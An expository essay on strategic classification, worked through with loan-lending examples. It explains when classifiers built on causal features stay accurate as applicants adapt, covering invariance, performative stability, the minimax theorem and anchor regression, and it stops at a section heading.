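# Causal classifiers under strategic adaptation: when they stay accurate, and whom they serve

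## Classifiers, adapting agents and the causes of an outcome

Strategic classification is the branch of machine learning that studies classifiers whose subjects know the rule and react to it. A classifier takes measured facts about a case, called features, and returns one of two decisions, such as granting or refusing a loan, or admitting or rejecting a student. A learning algorithm usually fits this rule to past cases, on the assumption that future cases will resemble them. But people who want the favourable decision have a reason to change their features until they qualify, which takes effort or money. When they do, the assumption fails, and the institution has to work with data that its own rule has altered.

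How much this hurts the institution depends on what the features have to do with the outcome. Góis, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Causal Features in Strategic Classification for Robustness and Alignment*, illustrate the point with a bank that predicts whether loan applicants will repay. In their example income is a cause of repayment. Education predicts repayment only because both reflect the applicant's socioeconomic status, which the bank cannot see. (In life, education probably raises income too. The example assumes that away to keep the two kinds of feature apart.)

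### The order of play

The bank, or more generally the institution, moves first. It learns a score f(x) from past data and publishes a decision rule h(x), which equals 1 (accept) when f(x) ≥ 0 and 0 (refuse) otherwise. The applicants, or agents, see the rule and change their features if doing so leaves them better off. Each applicant then either would or would not repay, given the features he now has. The bank's mistakes are counted after this, on the changed applicants and not the original ones. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game, meaning that one player commits to a move before the other responds. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) still presents strategic classification in this form.

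Góis and colleagues write the agent's reply, his best response, as

$$\Delta_h(x;\delta) = \arg\max_{x'} \; \delta\, h(x') - c(x,x').$$

Here x is the agent's starting features, and x' is any set of features he might change to. h(x') is 1 if the bank would accept x' and 0 if not, δ is what acceptance is worth to him, and c(x,x') is the cost of changing from x to x'. The "arg max" is the x' with the largest gain net of cost. An agent whom the bank already accepts has nothing to gain by changing, so he keeps his features. Any other agent finds the acceptable features that cost least to reach and changes to them if that cost is below δ, so δ also acts as a budget.

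In a hypothetical example, income is measured in thousands, each extra thousand takes one unit of effort, and δ = 5. If the bank accepts everyone who earns at least 40, an applicant earning 37 spends 3 units of effort to reach 40 and stops there, because going further would take more effort and gain nothing. An applicant earning 34 would need 6 units, which is more than δ, and so doesn't try.

With two features, the agent also chooses which to change and by how much. Suppose the bank adds income to twice the years of further education and accepts a total of 44, and suppose a year of education also costs one unit. An applicant with an income of 35 and two years of education has a total of 39. He could close the gap with 5 more units of income or 2.5 more years of education. If the costs of the two changes add up, he chooses education alone. If the cost is straight-line distance, he adds one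 unit of income and two years of education, at a cost of about 2.24. In both cases, the weights in the rule and the costs of changing the features determine where his effort goes, and he has no reason to care whether that effort makes him a better borrower.

### What causes what

Whether it does make him a better borrower is a question about causes. The causal graph that Góis and colleagues assume is short:

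$$X_c \rightarrow Y \leftarrow U \rightarrow X_s.$$

An arrow means "directly influences". Y is the outcome, 1 for repayment and 0 for default. X_c is the causal feature, income, and X_s is the spurious feature, education. U is the hidden variable, background. No arrow runs from X_s to Y, but the two are correlated because U influences both. No arrow connects U to X_c either, so background and income are unrelated in this model, which is a strong assumption for real borrowers.

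A function y_sco(x_c, u) turns income and background into a repayment score. In the deterministic version of the model, the applicant repays exactly when the score is at least zero. In the stochastic version, the score sets the probability of repayment through the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. In the loan example, let U be 1 if the applicant has family wealth and 0 if he has none, and suppose he repays exactly when income + 10U ≥ 40. An applicant with an income of 35 then repays if he has family wealth and defaults if he does not. The bank cannot tell these two cases apart from income alone, so it is tempted to use education as a clue.

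To intervene on a feature is to set it to a new value from outside while every other mechanism keeps working as before. If an applicant's income is raised from 35 to 40, the change passes along the arrow into Y. If he is given a diploma, nothing else changes, because X_s has no arrows out of it. Observing that someone has a diploma is different from giving him one. Suppose that at an income of 35, 80% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates have family wealth. Past data will then show repayment rates of 80% and 20%, and a bank that interprets the data correctly will rate a graduate far above a non-graduate. If all the non-graduates now acquire diplomas, still only 20% of them will repay, because the diplomas don't change their family wealth.

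The counterfactual outcome is the outcome the same applicant would have had with different features. Working it out takes three steps: using what is known about him to narrow down his hidden circumstances, replacing the features he changes, and recomputing Y with those circumstances held fixed. Góis and colleagues write the result as y(Δ_h(x), u), where Δ_h(x) is his new features and u is his unchanged hidden circumstances. A bank can't compute this for an individual because it doesn't know u, but it can reason about the average over all applicants with the same features.

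### Fixed outcomes and changing outcomes

The best-known early model has no such step. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, named the two players Jury and Contestant and motivated their game with a school that looks at how many books applicants' parents own. The number of books correlates with success at school, but books are cheap, and parents who learn of the criterion can fill an attic with volumes nobody reads. Jury publishes a classifier, and Contestant changes his input at a cost that both players know. Jury's payoff is the probability that her classifier, applied to the *changed* input, agrees with the truth about the *original* one. So whatever Contestant does, the right answer about him stays what it was. (Their labels are −1 and 1, so acceptance is worth 2 and Contestant moves only when the cost is below 2. That 2 plays the part of δ.)

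The bank's best threshold depends on whether raising an applicant's income makes him more likely to repay. Suppose all applicants lack family wealth, and so repay if they earn at least 40, and the budget is still 5. The bank sets its threshold at 40, and an applicant on 36 works his way up to it. In the Jury–Contestant model he remains a defaulter, so accepting him is an error. The bank can restore perfect accuracy by raising the threshold to just under 45, which only people who started at 40 or above can reach, but good borrowers who started below the new threshold must then raise their incomes to get a loan they deserved from the start. If income causes repayment, the applicant who climbed from 36 to 40 repays, so the bank can keep the threshold at 40 without making errors among these applicants.

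Horowitz and Rosenfeld (2023), in *Causal Strategic Classification*, argue that the assumption of fixed outcomes rarely holds. They show that it does hold when the classifier relies only on features that do not affect the outcome, and their causal version of the problem then reduces to the standard one. The attic of unread books is such a case. Most real scoring rules presumably mix both kinds of feature, so it is not safe to assume that every change is a trick or that every change is real. Horowitz and Rosenfeld add that outcomes can change for the worse, which a bank that hopes only for improvement would miss.

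### Gaming and improvement

Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020) drew the formal distinction between improvement and gaming in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*. Adaptation is improvement if it causes a positive change in the true outcome, and gaming if it changes the prediction but not the outcome. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants partly by their contributions to open-source projects. If contributing makes people better engineers, applicants who contribute more in order to get hired are improving. If skill leads people to contribute but contributing doesn't make them more skilled, the same behaviour is gaming. Past data can look the same in both cases, which is roughly why designing a rule that encourages improvement requires causal inference.

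Their exact definition concerns a rule and a whole population:

$$I(f) = \mathbb{E}_X\,\mathbb{E}\big[Y_{X:=\Delta(x,f)}(\{X=x\})\big] - \mathbb{E}[Y].$$

The first term is the average outcome if everyone with features x responds optimally to f, and the second is the average outcome before anyone responds. The rule incentivises improvement if I(f) is above zero and gaming otherwise. If ten applicants in a hundred switch from defaulting to repaying and four switch from repaying to defaulting, I(f) is 0.06, so the rule counts as incentivising improvement even though four outcomes worsened. If nobody reacts to a rule, I(f) is zero, so the definition oddly classes the rule as incentivising gaming.

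A rule built on non-causal features can produce real improvement instead of gaming, as a counterexample from Miller and colleagues shows. Suppose X causes Y, Y causes Z, and the institution scores people on Z alone. If changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing Z alone, agents raise both, and Y rises with X. In lending, for example, a course might award a certificate and also make it easier to earn more. Góis and colleagues mostly measure effort as a plain distance, which doesn't make joint changes easier in this way, so in their setting a rule based only on education leads agents to change only their education.

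An individual agent moves only to turn a refusal into an acceptance, so the prediction always goes from 0 to 1, while the outcome can be 0 or 1 both before and after the move. This gives four combinations, which Góis and colleagues describe with four labels. Before the move, a refused applicant is a true negative (TN) if they would default and a false negative (FN) if they would repay. After the move, an accepted applicant is a true positive (TP) if they repay and a false positive (FP) if they default.

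- **TN→TP, improvement.** The bank accepts incomes of 40 and above. An applicant on 36 with no family wealth would default. He raises his income to 40 and repays. The bank was right about him before and is right about him now.
- **FN→TP, wasted effort.** Another applicant on 36 does have family wealth and would have repaid anyway. He too climbs to 40. The bank loses an error, and he has spent 4 units on a loan he could have carried from the start.
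- **TN→FP, gaming.** The bank counts education as well. The applicant on 35 with two years of education and no family wealth buys another two and a half years, gets the loan and defaults.
- **FN→FP, reversed incentive.** A subsidised loan is open only to people who earn 28 or less. An applicant on 31 with family wealth would repay, but the bank refuses him. He cuts his hours, drops to 28, gets the loan, and now can't keep up the payments.

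Under the broad definition, the second applicant is also gaming, because the prediction about him changes but his outcome doesn't. Góis and colleagues use "gaming" only for the third case, where the bank's accuracy falls. In the fourth case, accuracy stays the same because one error replaces another. A summary table in their appendix marks this case as a loss for the institution, which doesn't fit their own definition.

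The reversed incentive requires one of two special conditions: the rule rewards a fall in a causal feature, or the outcome gets worse once a feature rises too far. Horowitz and Rosenfeld built the second condition into a spam dataset with simulated responses. A method that accounted for people's responses but treated outcomes as fixed turned 7.2% of cases from a positive outcome to a negative one. It also estimated its accuracy at 91.2%, when the true figure was 84.0%.

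### Counting errors and describing shifts

The simplest measure of the bank's performance is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so that its average is the error rate. After adaptation that average is

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,u}\big[\ell_{0\text{-}1}\big(h(\Delta_h(x)),\, y(\Delta_h(x),u)\big)\big].$$

The rule h enters it directly, as the decision, and indirectly through Δ_h, which affects both the features the bank sees and the outcomes it tries to predict. Ordinary training ignores the indirect effect. Góis and colleagues call an institution strategic if it accounts for this effect when choosing h.

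Cross-entropy applies when the bank states a probability of repayment instead of a yes or no. The loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the bank gave to what happened. A 90% forecast of repayment gives a loss of about 0.11 (in natural logarithms) if the applicant repays and about 2.30 if he defaults. As a forecast approaches certainty, the loss for being wrong grows without limit, whereas the 0-1 loss never exceeds 1.

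Invariance means that the distribution of Y given certain features stays the same when the distribution of those features changes. Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the features for which this holds. For example, more applicants may earn 40 than before, while the share of repayers among those earning 40 stays the same. Invariance fails for the graduates above, because the repayment rate among diploma holders changes once people start getting diplomas to influence the bank's decision.

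A bank can respond by ignoring education. A causal classifier uses only causal features, while an all-features classifier may use everything observed. The causal classifier discards a feature that helped prediction on past data, so it isn't guaranteed to do better. How large can each classifier's error become once applicants adapt? When is the causal classifier the best rule available, even compared with rules that use more features? And if the bank does better by anticipating how applicants will adapt, are the applicants also better off, or worse off?

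## How adaptation changes the data

Once applicants have adapted, the bank sees each of them only at his new features. Some of the people who now earn 40 always earned 40, and others have just arrived from below, so the repayment rate at 40 depends on who the newcomers are. Horowitz and Rosenfeld keep track of them with an inverse response,

$$\Delta_h^{-1}(x') = \{x : \Delta_h(x) = x'\},$$

the set of all starting points from which an agent ends up at x'. If the bank accepts incomes of 40 and above and the budget is 5, the inverse response of 40 contains 40 itself and every income between 35 and 40. The inverse response of 37 is empty, because everyone who earned 37 has left. What then happens to the repayment rate at x' depends on which features the rule uses.

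### Rules that use only spurious features

If a rule looks only at education, each newcomer brings his old outcome with him. The new repayment rate at a given level of education is therefore an average of the old rates at the levels people came from, weighted by how many came from each. Lemma 1 of Horowitz and Rosenfeld writes this as

$$p^h(y \mid x_s') = \int_{x_s \in \Delta_h^{-1}(x_s')} \frac{p(x_s)}{p^h(x_s')}\; p(y \mid x_s)\, dx_s,$$

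where p is the distribution before adaptation and p^h the distribution after agents have responded to h. The fraction is the share of people now at x'_s who started at x_s.

Suppose 400 applicants have 0, 1, 2 or 3 years of further education, with 100 at each level, and the repayment rates at those levels are 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%. The bank accepts anyone with at least 2 years, since more than half of the applicants at each of those levels repay. A year of study costs one unit and δ is 2.5, so applicants with 0 or 1 year study until they have 2. There are now 300 people at 2 years, of whom 20 + 40 + 60 = 120 repay, so the repayment rate there has fallen from 60% to 40%. Both the distribution of education and P(Y|X_s) have changed, so this is more than covariate shift.

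The bank could have worked this out in advance from the old table, provided it knew the budget and the cost. Horowitz and Rosenfeld conclude more generally that, with spurious features only, the distribution before adaptation is enough to construct the best classifier. Here the best rule demands 4 years. Only applicants who began with 2 or 3 years can reach 4 by adapting, and the bank makes 120 errors in 400 decisions, as few as if nobody had adapted. But these two groups now have identical features, so the bank can no longer tell them apart, and collecting more adapted data wouldn't help.

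### Rules that use only causal features

When a newcomer has raised his income, his outcome may have changed too. For this case, Lemma 2 adds the assumption that X_c and U are independent and shows that P(Y|X_c) is the same after adaptation as before, whatever rule the institution chose.

The derivation is short. Before adaptation, the repayment rate at income x_c is an average over the hidden circumstances of the people who earn x_c:

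$$P(Y=1 \mid x_c) = \int P(Y=1 \mid x_c, u)\, p(u \mid x_c)\, du = \int P(Y=1 \mid x_c, u)\, p(u)\, du.$$

Independence gives the second equality. After adaptation, income and circumstances still determine repayment in the same way, so the repayment rate at a given income can change only if the mix of circumstances there changes. The new mix is an average of p(u|x_c) over the incomes people came from. By independence, p(u|x_c) equals p(u) at each of those incomes, so their average is also p(u) and the repayment rate does not change.

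Suppose applicants repay when income + 10U ≥ 40, where U = 1 for the 30% at every income who have family wealth and 0 for everyone else. Then nobody repays below an income of 30, 30% repay between 30 and 40, and everybody repays from 40 up. A lenient bank accepts incomes of 32 and above. A hundred people already earn 32, and another hundred raise their income from 28 to 32. None of these newcomers would have repaid at 28, but the 30 with family wealth repay at 32. With 60 of the 200 people repaying, the repayment rate at 32 stays at 30%. If the newcomers had kept their old outcomes, as in Lemma 1, the rate would have halved to 15%.

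The bank's overall error rate can still change, because it now has twice as many borrowers at an income where 70% default. Kühne, Schur and Peters (2026), in *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets*, reach the same conclusion for a wider class of games, in which a leader publishes a prediction function and a follower then intervenes on some of the features. If the leader predicts from the direct causes of Y, the follower can change the distribution of those causes but not the best prediction given them. For a numerical outcome that equals a function of its causes plus independent noise, the average squared error also stays constant. Repayment is a yes-or-no outcome, so that stronger guarantee doesn't apply to the bank.

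### Rules that use both

Lemma 3 covers a rule that uses every feature and makes no assumption of independence. Adaptation gives

$$p^h(y \mid x') = \int p(y \mid x_c', u)\, \nu_h(u;x')\, p(u)\, du, \qquad \nu_h(u;x') = \int_{x \in \Delta_h^{-1}(x')} \frac{p(x \mid u)}{p^h(x')}\, dx.$$

The weight ν_h is the share of people now at x' who have hidden circumstances u, divided by the share of the whole population who have u. If 50% of all applicants have family wealth and 80% of those now at x' do, the weight on family wealth is 1.6.

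The weight ν_h compares the people at x' with the whole population, whereas covariate shift is about whether they differ from the people who were at x' *before*. The weight is therefore not quite the measure of departure from covariate shift that Horowitz and Rosenfeld take it to be. They treat covariate shift as holding approximately where the weight is close to 1 for every u.

In the diploma example, 80% of graduates and 20% of non-graduates repaid, thanks to family wealth. If half the applicants are graduates, the weight on family wealth among diploma holders is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 before anyone adapts. After all the non-graduates have acquired diplomas, half of the diploma holders have family wealth and the weight is 1, but the repayment rate among them has fallen from 80% to 50%. A weight of 1 means only that the rate at x' equals the rate that would result from an intervention that set everyone's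 features to x'. The ratio of the weight after adaptation to the weight before it measures the departure from covariate shift.

### Where invariance breaks

Without the independence of X_c and U, which Góis and colleagues assume, even a rule that uses only causes can lose its invariance.

Suppose half the agents have x_c = 0 and half have x_c = 1, and that the outcome is positive only if x_c = 1 and U = 1. Let U be 1 for 80% of the agents at 1 and for 20% of those at 0. The institution accepts agents with x_c = 1, and everyone at 0 is able to move to 1 and does. Out of 100 agents, 40 of the 50 who started at 1 have U = 1, but only 10 of the 50 who moved do. P(Y=1|x_c=1) therefore falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

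The newcomers changed a cause of Y, and ten of them went from a negative outcome to a positive one as a result. But x_c = 1 had also been evidence of U = 1, and it became weaker evidence as more people moved there. If only half of the agents at x_c = 0 had moved, with the same mix of U, the rate at x_c = 1 would have been 45 in 75, or 60%. The rate the institution finds at x_c = 1 therefore depends on how many people its rule has led to move there.

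Independence at the start isn't enough either if the cost of moving depends on U, because the movers are then a selected group. In a modified example, U = 1 for half the agents at both values of x_c, so the initial rate at x_c = 1 is 50%. Let U be family wealth, and suppose that only agents who have it can afford to move, perhaps because they can live without a wage while they train for a better job. Then 25 agents move, all with U = 1, and the rate rises to 50 in 75, about 67%. If instead only agents without family wealth move, because they need the loan most, the rate falls to 25 in 75, about 33%.

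The proof in Horowitz and Rosenfeld excludes such selection by assuming that an agent's response depends only on the agent's observed features. Kühne and colleagues also exclude it, because in their games a follower who changes a cause of Y can react only to observed variables and to fresh, independent noise.

A feature that the classifier ignores can also cause selection. Suppose X_c and U are still independent, but half of the 50 agents at x_c = 0 are graduates, 20 of these 25 have U = 1, and only graduates can raise their income. The rate at x_c = 1 then rises from 50% to 60% (45 of 75). The cost doesn't depend directly on U, but education affects who moves and is correlated with U. So Lemma 2 holds only if how an agent changes X_c doesn't depend on anything related to U.

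Some failures have nothing to do with adaptation. *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection* (2026) points out that when an institution observes only some of the causes of an outcome, a shift in the unobserved causes can break invariance even though the mechanism behind the outcome stays the same. In the loan example, a recession that destroys family savings would lower repayment rates among applicants with incomes between 30 and 40, even if no applicant had reacted to the bank's rule.

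### What retraining does

Institutions usually respond to changed data by refitting their model and deploying it again. Performative prediction is the study of such loops, in which a deployed model affects the data that will train its successor. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, builds on the framework he introduced with colleagues in 2020. Its central notion is performative stability. A predictor h is performatively stable if refitting on the data it produces gives no reason to replace it:

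$$h \in \arg\min_{f}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}(h)}\big[\ell(f(x), y)\big].$$

Here D(h) is the distribution of features and outcomes after people have responded to h, and ℓ is the loss used in training. (The definition takes for granted that the institution learns everyone's outcome. A bank normally doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid.)

Stability follows from invariance. Suppose the institution forecasts P(Y=1|x_c) at each x_c, accepts people whose forecast is high enough, and trains with squared error or cross-entropy. The best forecast at each x_c is the share of positive outcomes there. Adaptation changes how many people are at each x_c, and therefore how much that point counts in training, but it doesn't change the best forecast there. If the model family contains P(Y|X_c), refitting returns the same function and the decision rule doesn't change.

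Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, proves a more general version, in which the forecast may influence the outcome directly. He assumes that the average outcome at x is αf\*(x) + βh(x), where f\* is a signal that doesn't depend on the model, α > 0 is its strength, and β is the strength of the feedback. Ordinary least-squares refitting then gives

$$f_{t+1} = \alpha f^* + \beta f_t,$$

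however the feature distribution has shifted. Invariance is the case β = 0, where the first refit returns αf\* and so does every later one. A bank might well face a positive β if it charges risky-looking applicants more interest, since the higher payments could themselves cause defaults. With αf\* = 0.3 at some income and β = 0.5, a bank that starts from a forecast of 0.3 next finds a repayment rate of 0.45, then 0.525, and gradually approaches 0.6. That limit is stable, but it is partly the bank's own doing.

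The condition on the model family matters. In the example where 30% of applicants have family wealth, the bank's model might give a single forecast to everyone who earns between 35 and 45. Of the 200 people in this band, 100 earn less than 40 and repay at a rate of 30%, and 100 earn 40 or more and all repay. The forecast is 65%, and the bank accepts the whole band. Another 200 people, who earned between 31 and 34, then raise their incomes to 35, where 60 of them repay. Although the repayment rate at each income hasn't changed, only 190 of the 400 people now in the band repay, or 47.5%, and a bank that lends only when more than half repay will refuse all of them.

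Hardt also assumes that adaptation doesn't empty a range of feature values that people used to have, or fill one that nobody had. Agents who stop exactly at the threshold violate this assumption because they leave a gap just below it. The old function still fits the remaining data as well as any other, so it meets the definition of stability. But the data no longer determine what the function should be inside the gap, and a flexible model might return something different there.

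Agents may also move to places where the institution had little data, so its estimate of P(Y|X_c) can be poor there even if the true function never changes. In simulations by Kühne and colleagues with a nonlinear outcome, the follower could raise the error of a predictor based on causes alone, partly by moving the population to where the fitted function was wrong. That predictor's error became steadier with more training data, but the error of a predictor that used all variables did not.

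If X_c and U are dependent, retraining may never settle. Take the agents for whom P(Y=1|x_c=1) fell from 0.8 to 0.5, and suppose lending pays only if at least 60% of borrowers repay. In the first year the bank sees 80% repayment at x_c = 1 and accepts applicants with that value. Everyone then moves to x_c = 1, the repayment rate there drops to 50%, and the bank refits its rule and refuses everyone. The next group of applicants has no reason to move, so the rate at x_c = 1 is 80% again and the bank resumes lending. No fixed rule based on x_c is stable here, even though x_c is a cause of repayment.

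*Causal Prediction Can Induce Performative Stability* (Kulynych, 2022) explicitly links causes to stability, but two versions of the workshop paper's abstract make different claims. In one, a model that uses features forming a Markov blanket of the outcome Y "might not require any further adaptation" after deployment. A Markov blanket is a set of variables that, once known, makes all other variables uninformative about Y. In the other version, the model uses only features that directly affect the outcome, and the claim that it does not require further adaptation is unhedged.

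For the bank, these are different sets of features. Because family background is hidden, education still helps predict repayment once income is known, so the smallest blanket of observed features contains both education and income. A bank that used this blanket would have to revise its rule as soon as applicants started buying diplomas. The claim about direct causes holds for the bank under the conditions of Lemma 2, but not without them, as the lending cycle above shows.

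Kühne and colleagues point out that a Markov blanket may also fail to be invariant because it can contain effects of Y that the follower can manipulate. They instead use a stable blanket, which drops those effects and everything downstream of them but keeps effects that the follower can't influence. So features other than direct causes can sometimes survive adaptation.

### Stable rules and better rules

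A stable rule does at least as well as any alternative on the data it produces. But the alternatives would have produced different data, so a fair comparison measures each rule's expected loss on the data that rule produces. This is called performative risk, and a stable rule does not necessarily minimise it.

Perdomo proves that in some settings a stable predictor has the highest performative risk of all the predictors under comparison. His result concerns forecasts that change outcomes but not features, so it isn't directly about strategic classification. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) describes a less extreme case, in which a predictor of what would happen without decision support is stable under certain assumptions but doesn't minimise performative risk.

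A causal classifier can have the same problem even when invariance holds perfectly. Suppose 70% of applicants have family wealth, independently of income, so that 70% of those earning between 30 and 40 repay. A bank that accepts applicants at any income where more than half repay sets its threshold at 30, and this rule is stable. Suppose also that 100 applicants earn 27, 100 earn 32 and 100 earn 37, each with a budget of 5. Those earning 27 raise their income to 30, the bank accepts all 300, and 90 default.

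With a threshold of 40, the applicants on 37 raise their income to 40 and all repay. The bank correctly refuses those on 27, since none of them would have repaid at that income. It also refuses those on 32, who can't raise their income that far. Of these, 70 would have repaid, so the bank makes 70 errors instead of 90. But if it refits on the data from this stricter rule, it will find that 70% of the people on 32 repay and lower the threshold to 30 again.

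## Why invariance limits the worst case

So far, the changes in the bank's data have come from one particular reaction to one particular rule. An older line of research, on distribution shift, studies more broadly how large a predictor's error can get when it learns from one distribution and is then applied to cases from another. Its expected loss on those cases is called the out-of-distribution risk. The new cases might come from another hospital, another year or a laboratory experiment, rather than from people responding to a published rule, and the distribution can shift in any way that the assumptions allow.

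### The minimax theorem

Rojas-Carulla, Schölkopf and colleagues (2015), in *Invariant Models for Causal Transfer Learning*, consider a learner who has data from several training tasks (several hospitals, say) and must predict Y in a new task where nobody has recorded the outcomes yet. They make three assumptions:

- **A1.** For some subset S\* of the features, the distribution of Y given those features is the same in every training task.
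- **A1′.** It is also the same in the new task.
- **A2.** Y is a linear function of the features in S\* plus noise, and the noise is independent of those features and has the same distribution everywhere.

The learner can test A1 on the training data but cannot yet test A1′, because A1′ concerns outcomes that nobody has seen. Rojas-Carulla and colleagues believe that no nontrivial result is possible without some assumption of this kind. In an appendix, they drop A2 and prove the theorem for continuous functions in general.

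Let 𝒫 be the set of all distributions in which Y has the same distribution given the features in S\* (there is also a technical condition on densities). The theorem is that

$$f_{S^*} \in \arg\min_{f}\; \sup_{P\in\mathcal{P}}\; \mathbb{E}_P\big[(Y-f(X))^2\big], \qquad f_{S^*}(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X_{S^*}=x_{S^*}].$$

In the formula, a predictor f may use every feature, and its worst case is its largest mean squared error on any distribution in 𝒫. The average of Y given the invariant features is minimax, meaning that no predictor has a smaller worst-case error.

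For any distribution Q in 𝒫 and any rival predictor f that also uses other features, the proof constructs a new distribution P. It leaves the invariant features and Y as they are under Q and makes the other features independent of them. For the bank, this amounts to shuffling the education records at random among the applicants. P is still in 𝒫, because the shuffle doesn't change the relation between income and repayment. But education now carries no information about repayment, so no predictor has a lower error than the average of Y given income, and the error of f is at least as large as that of f_S\*. The error of f_S\* is the same under P as under Q, since it ignores education. So for every Q there is a distribution on which f does at least as badly as f_S\* does on Q, which means the worst-case error of f is at least as large as that of f_S\*.

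The theorem holds for any invariant set, causal or not. Causes come in as a reason to believe A1′. If the tasks differ only through interventions on variables other than Y, and the data include all of Y's direct causes, those causes form an invariant set. The bank doesn't observe U, but income alone is still invariant as long as U is independent of income and keeps its distribution. (If the causes are unknown, the learner has to search for an invariant set, for which invariant causal prediction is one procedure.)

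With squared error, the ceiling is the largest variance of Y at any value of x_c, because 𝒫 includes distributions that put nearly everyone where Y is hardest to predict. For a yes-or-no outcome with repayment rate p, this variance is p(1−p), which never exceeds 0.25. In the earlier diploma example, half the applicants with an income of 35 are graduates, and 80% of the graduates and 20% of the rest repay. A forecast of 50% for everyone has a mean squared error of 0.25, while a forecast of 80% or 20%, depending on education, has an error of 0.16. If someone shuffles the diplomas, the error of the education-based forecast rises to 0.34. If the relation reverses completely, so that all non-graduates repay and no graduates do, it rises to 0.64.

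The complete reversal belongs to 𝒫, but applicants have no reason to bring it about, since those with family wealth would have to give up their diplomas. One would instead expect every non-graduate to get a diploma. The bank then forecasts an 80% chance of repayment for everyone, but only half repay, so the error is 0.34. This is higher than the causal forecast's error but far below the worst case that the theorem guards against.

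### A linear example

A numerical outcome makes it easier to see how the size of the shift matters. Let X_c, U and N be independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and let

$$Y = X_c + U, \qquad X_s = U + N.$$

The best causal predictor of Y is X_c. It doesn't capture U, so its mean squared error is 1. X_s is a noisy measurement of U, and half of its variance is noise, so the best estimate of U from X_s is X_s/2. The best predictor that uses all features is therefore X_c + X_s/2, and its mean squared error is 0.5.

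Now suppose that X_s rises by d for everyone while U stays where it was. The prediction is off by U − (U + N + d)/2, or (U − N − d)/2, and the mean of its square is

$$0.5 + \frac{d^2}{4}.$$

This error exceeds 1 when d exceeds √2, or about 1.41. It is 4.5 at d = 4 and 25.5 at d = 10, and it has no upper limit. The causal predictor's error stays at 1 for every d. A shift in X_c affects neither error, because it changes Y and both predictions by the same amount.

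The theorem covers every value of d, but agents have limited effort. If raising X_s by one unit takes one unit of effort, no agent raises it by more than δ, and the all-features predictor's error is at most 0.5 + δ²/4. This bound holds even if each agent chooses a shift based on their features. The predictor's errors before the shift are unrelated to those features, so the shifts add only a quarter of their average square to the error.

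With δ = 1 the all-features error is at most 0.75, and the causal predictor is the worse choice whatever the agents do. With δ = 2 the limit is 1.5, but the error only gets there if everyone moves by the full two units. If a quarter of the agents do so and the others stay put, the error is 0.75 again. So a proof that causal prediction has the best worst case tells an institution rather little until it also knows how far people will move and how many of them will bother. (These are errors in predicting a number. Errors in accepting and refusing people behave somewhat differently.)

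### Shifts of limited size

If the shift has a known limit, the institution can do better than either predictor by giving X_s a smaller weight. The error of the predictor X_c + bX_s after a shift of d is

$$(1-b)^2 + b^2(1+d^2).$$

If the shift d can take any value up to D, the weight b = 1/(2 + D²) minimizes the worst-case error. With no shift, b is 1/2, which gives the all-features predictor. As D grows, b falls toward 0, which would give the causal predictor, but it reaches 0 only in the limit of unbounded shifts. For D = 2, the best weight is 1/6, and the errors are as follows.

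| Actual shift d | All-features (b = 1/2) | Compromise (b = 1/6) | Causal (b = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 4.50 | 1.17 | 1.00 |

The compromise beats the causal predictor at every shift up to about 3.16, which is well beyond the limit it was built for.

Rothenhäusler, Meinshausen and colleagues (2018), in *Anchor regression*, developed a way to learn such a compromise from data. It needs an anchor, which is a variable that records some outside source of variation in the training data, such as the year or the laboratory batch. The method splits the prediction error into the part that the anchor can linearly predict and the part that it can't, and weights the first part by a number γ:

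$$b^{\gamma} = \arg\min_b\; \mathbb{E}\big[((\mathrm{Id}-P_A)(Y-X^{\top}b))^2\big] + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[(P_A(Y-X^{\top}b))^2\big].$$

P_A projects onto the anchor, so P_A(Y − Xᵀb) is the part of the error predictable from the anchor, and Id is the identity. At γ = 1 the two terms add up to the ordinary squared error, so the method is least squares. As γ grows, the method increasingly avoids predictors whose errors vary with the anchor. In the limit it gives the causal coefficients, provided that the anchor affects Y only through the features and is unrelated to the hidden causes.

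Suppose the bank in the linear example has data from two equally large cohorts, and an outside event raised X_s by one unit for everyone in the first and lowered it by one unit for everyone in the second. With the cohort as anchor, the bank minimises (1−b)² + b² + γb², where γ takes the place of D². Setting γ = 4 gives b = 1/6, the compromise in the table, which is the best protection against shifts up to twice as large as those in the data. Rothenhäusler and colleagues prove that, for linear models generally, the penalised error equals the worst-case mean squared error over all shifts up to a size that γ determines.

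The anchor regression paper gives an example in which a single feature X both causes Y and shares a hidden cause with it, a structure that the causal graph of Góis and colleagues rules out. The equations are X = A + H + noise and Y = X + 2H + noise, where H is hidden and A, the anchor, is 1 or −1 with equal probability. One unit of X adds one unit to Y, but least squares gives a coefficient of about 1.67 because X and H tend to be high together. If X then shifts by 1.8, the mean squared error is about 4.7 for least squares and 5 for the true causal coefficient. Anchor regression with γ = 5, which covers shifts of up to √5 (about 2.24), has an error of about 4.3.

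Anchor regression protects only against shifts in the directions in which the anchor shifted the variables during training. This is a problem for an institution about to publish its first rule, because it has no record of anyone buying a diploma to satisfy it. If the bank's cohorts differed only in income, no value of γ would reduce the weight on education.

The causal predictor is itself vulnerable to shifts in the hidden cause. If U rises by t for everyone in the linear example, X_s rises too, so the all-features prediction captures half of the increase. The all-features error becomes 0.5 + t²/4, while the causal error becomes 1 + t². The causal predictor is worse at every t, and at t = 2 the errors are 5 and 1.5. Rothenhäusler and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations that shifted the hidden variable, where prediction with the direct causal effect had a larger error than least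 squares or anchor regression for every size of shift. The minimax theorem still holds only because A1′ excludes such shifts, including the recession in the earlier loan example.

### What it costs to leave features out

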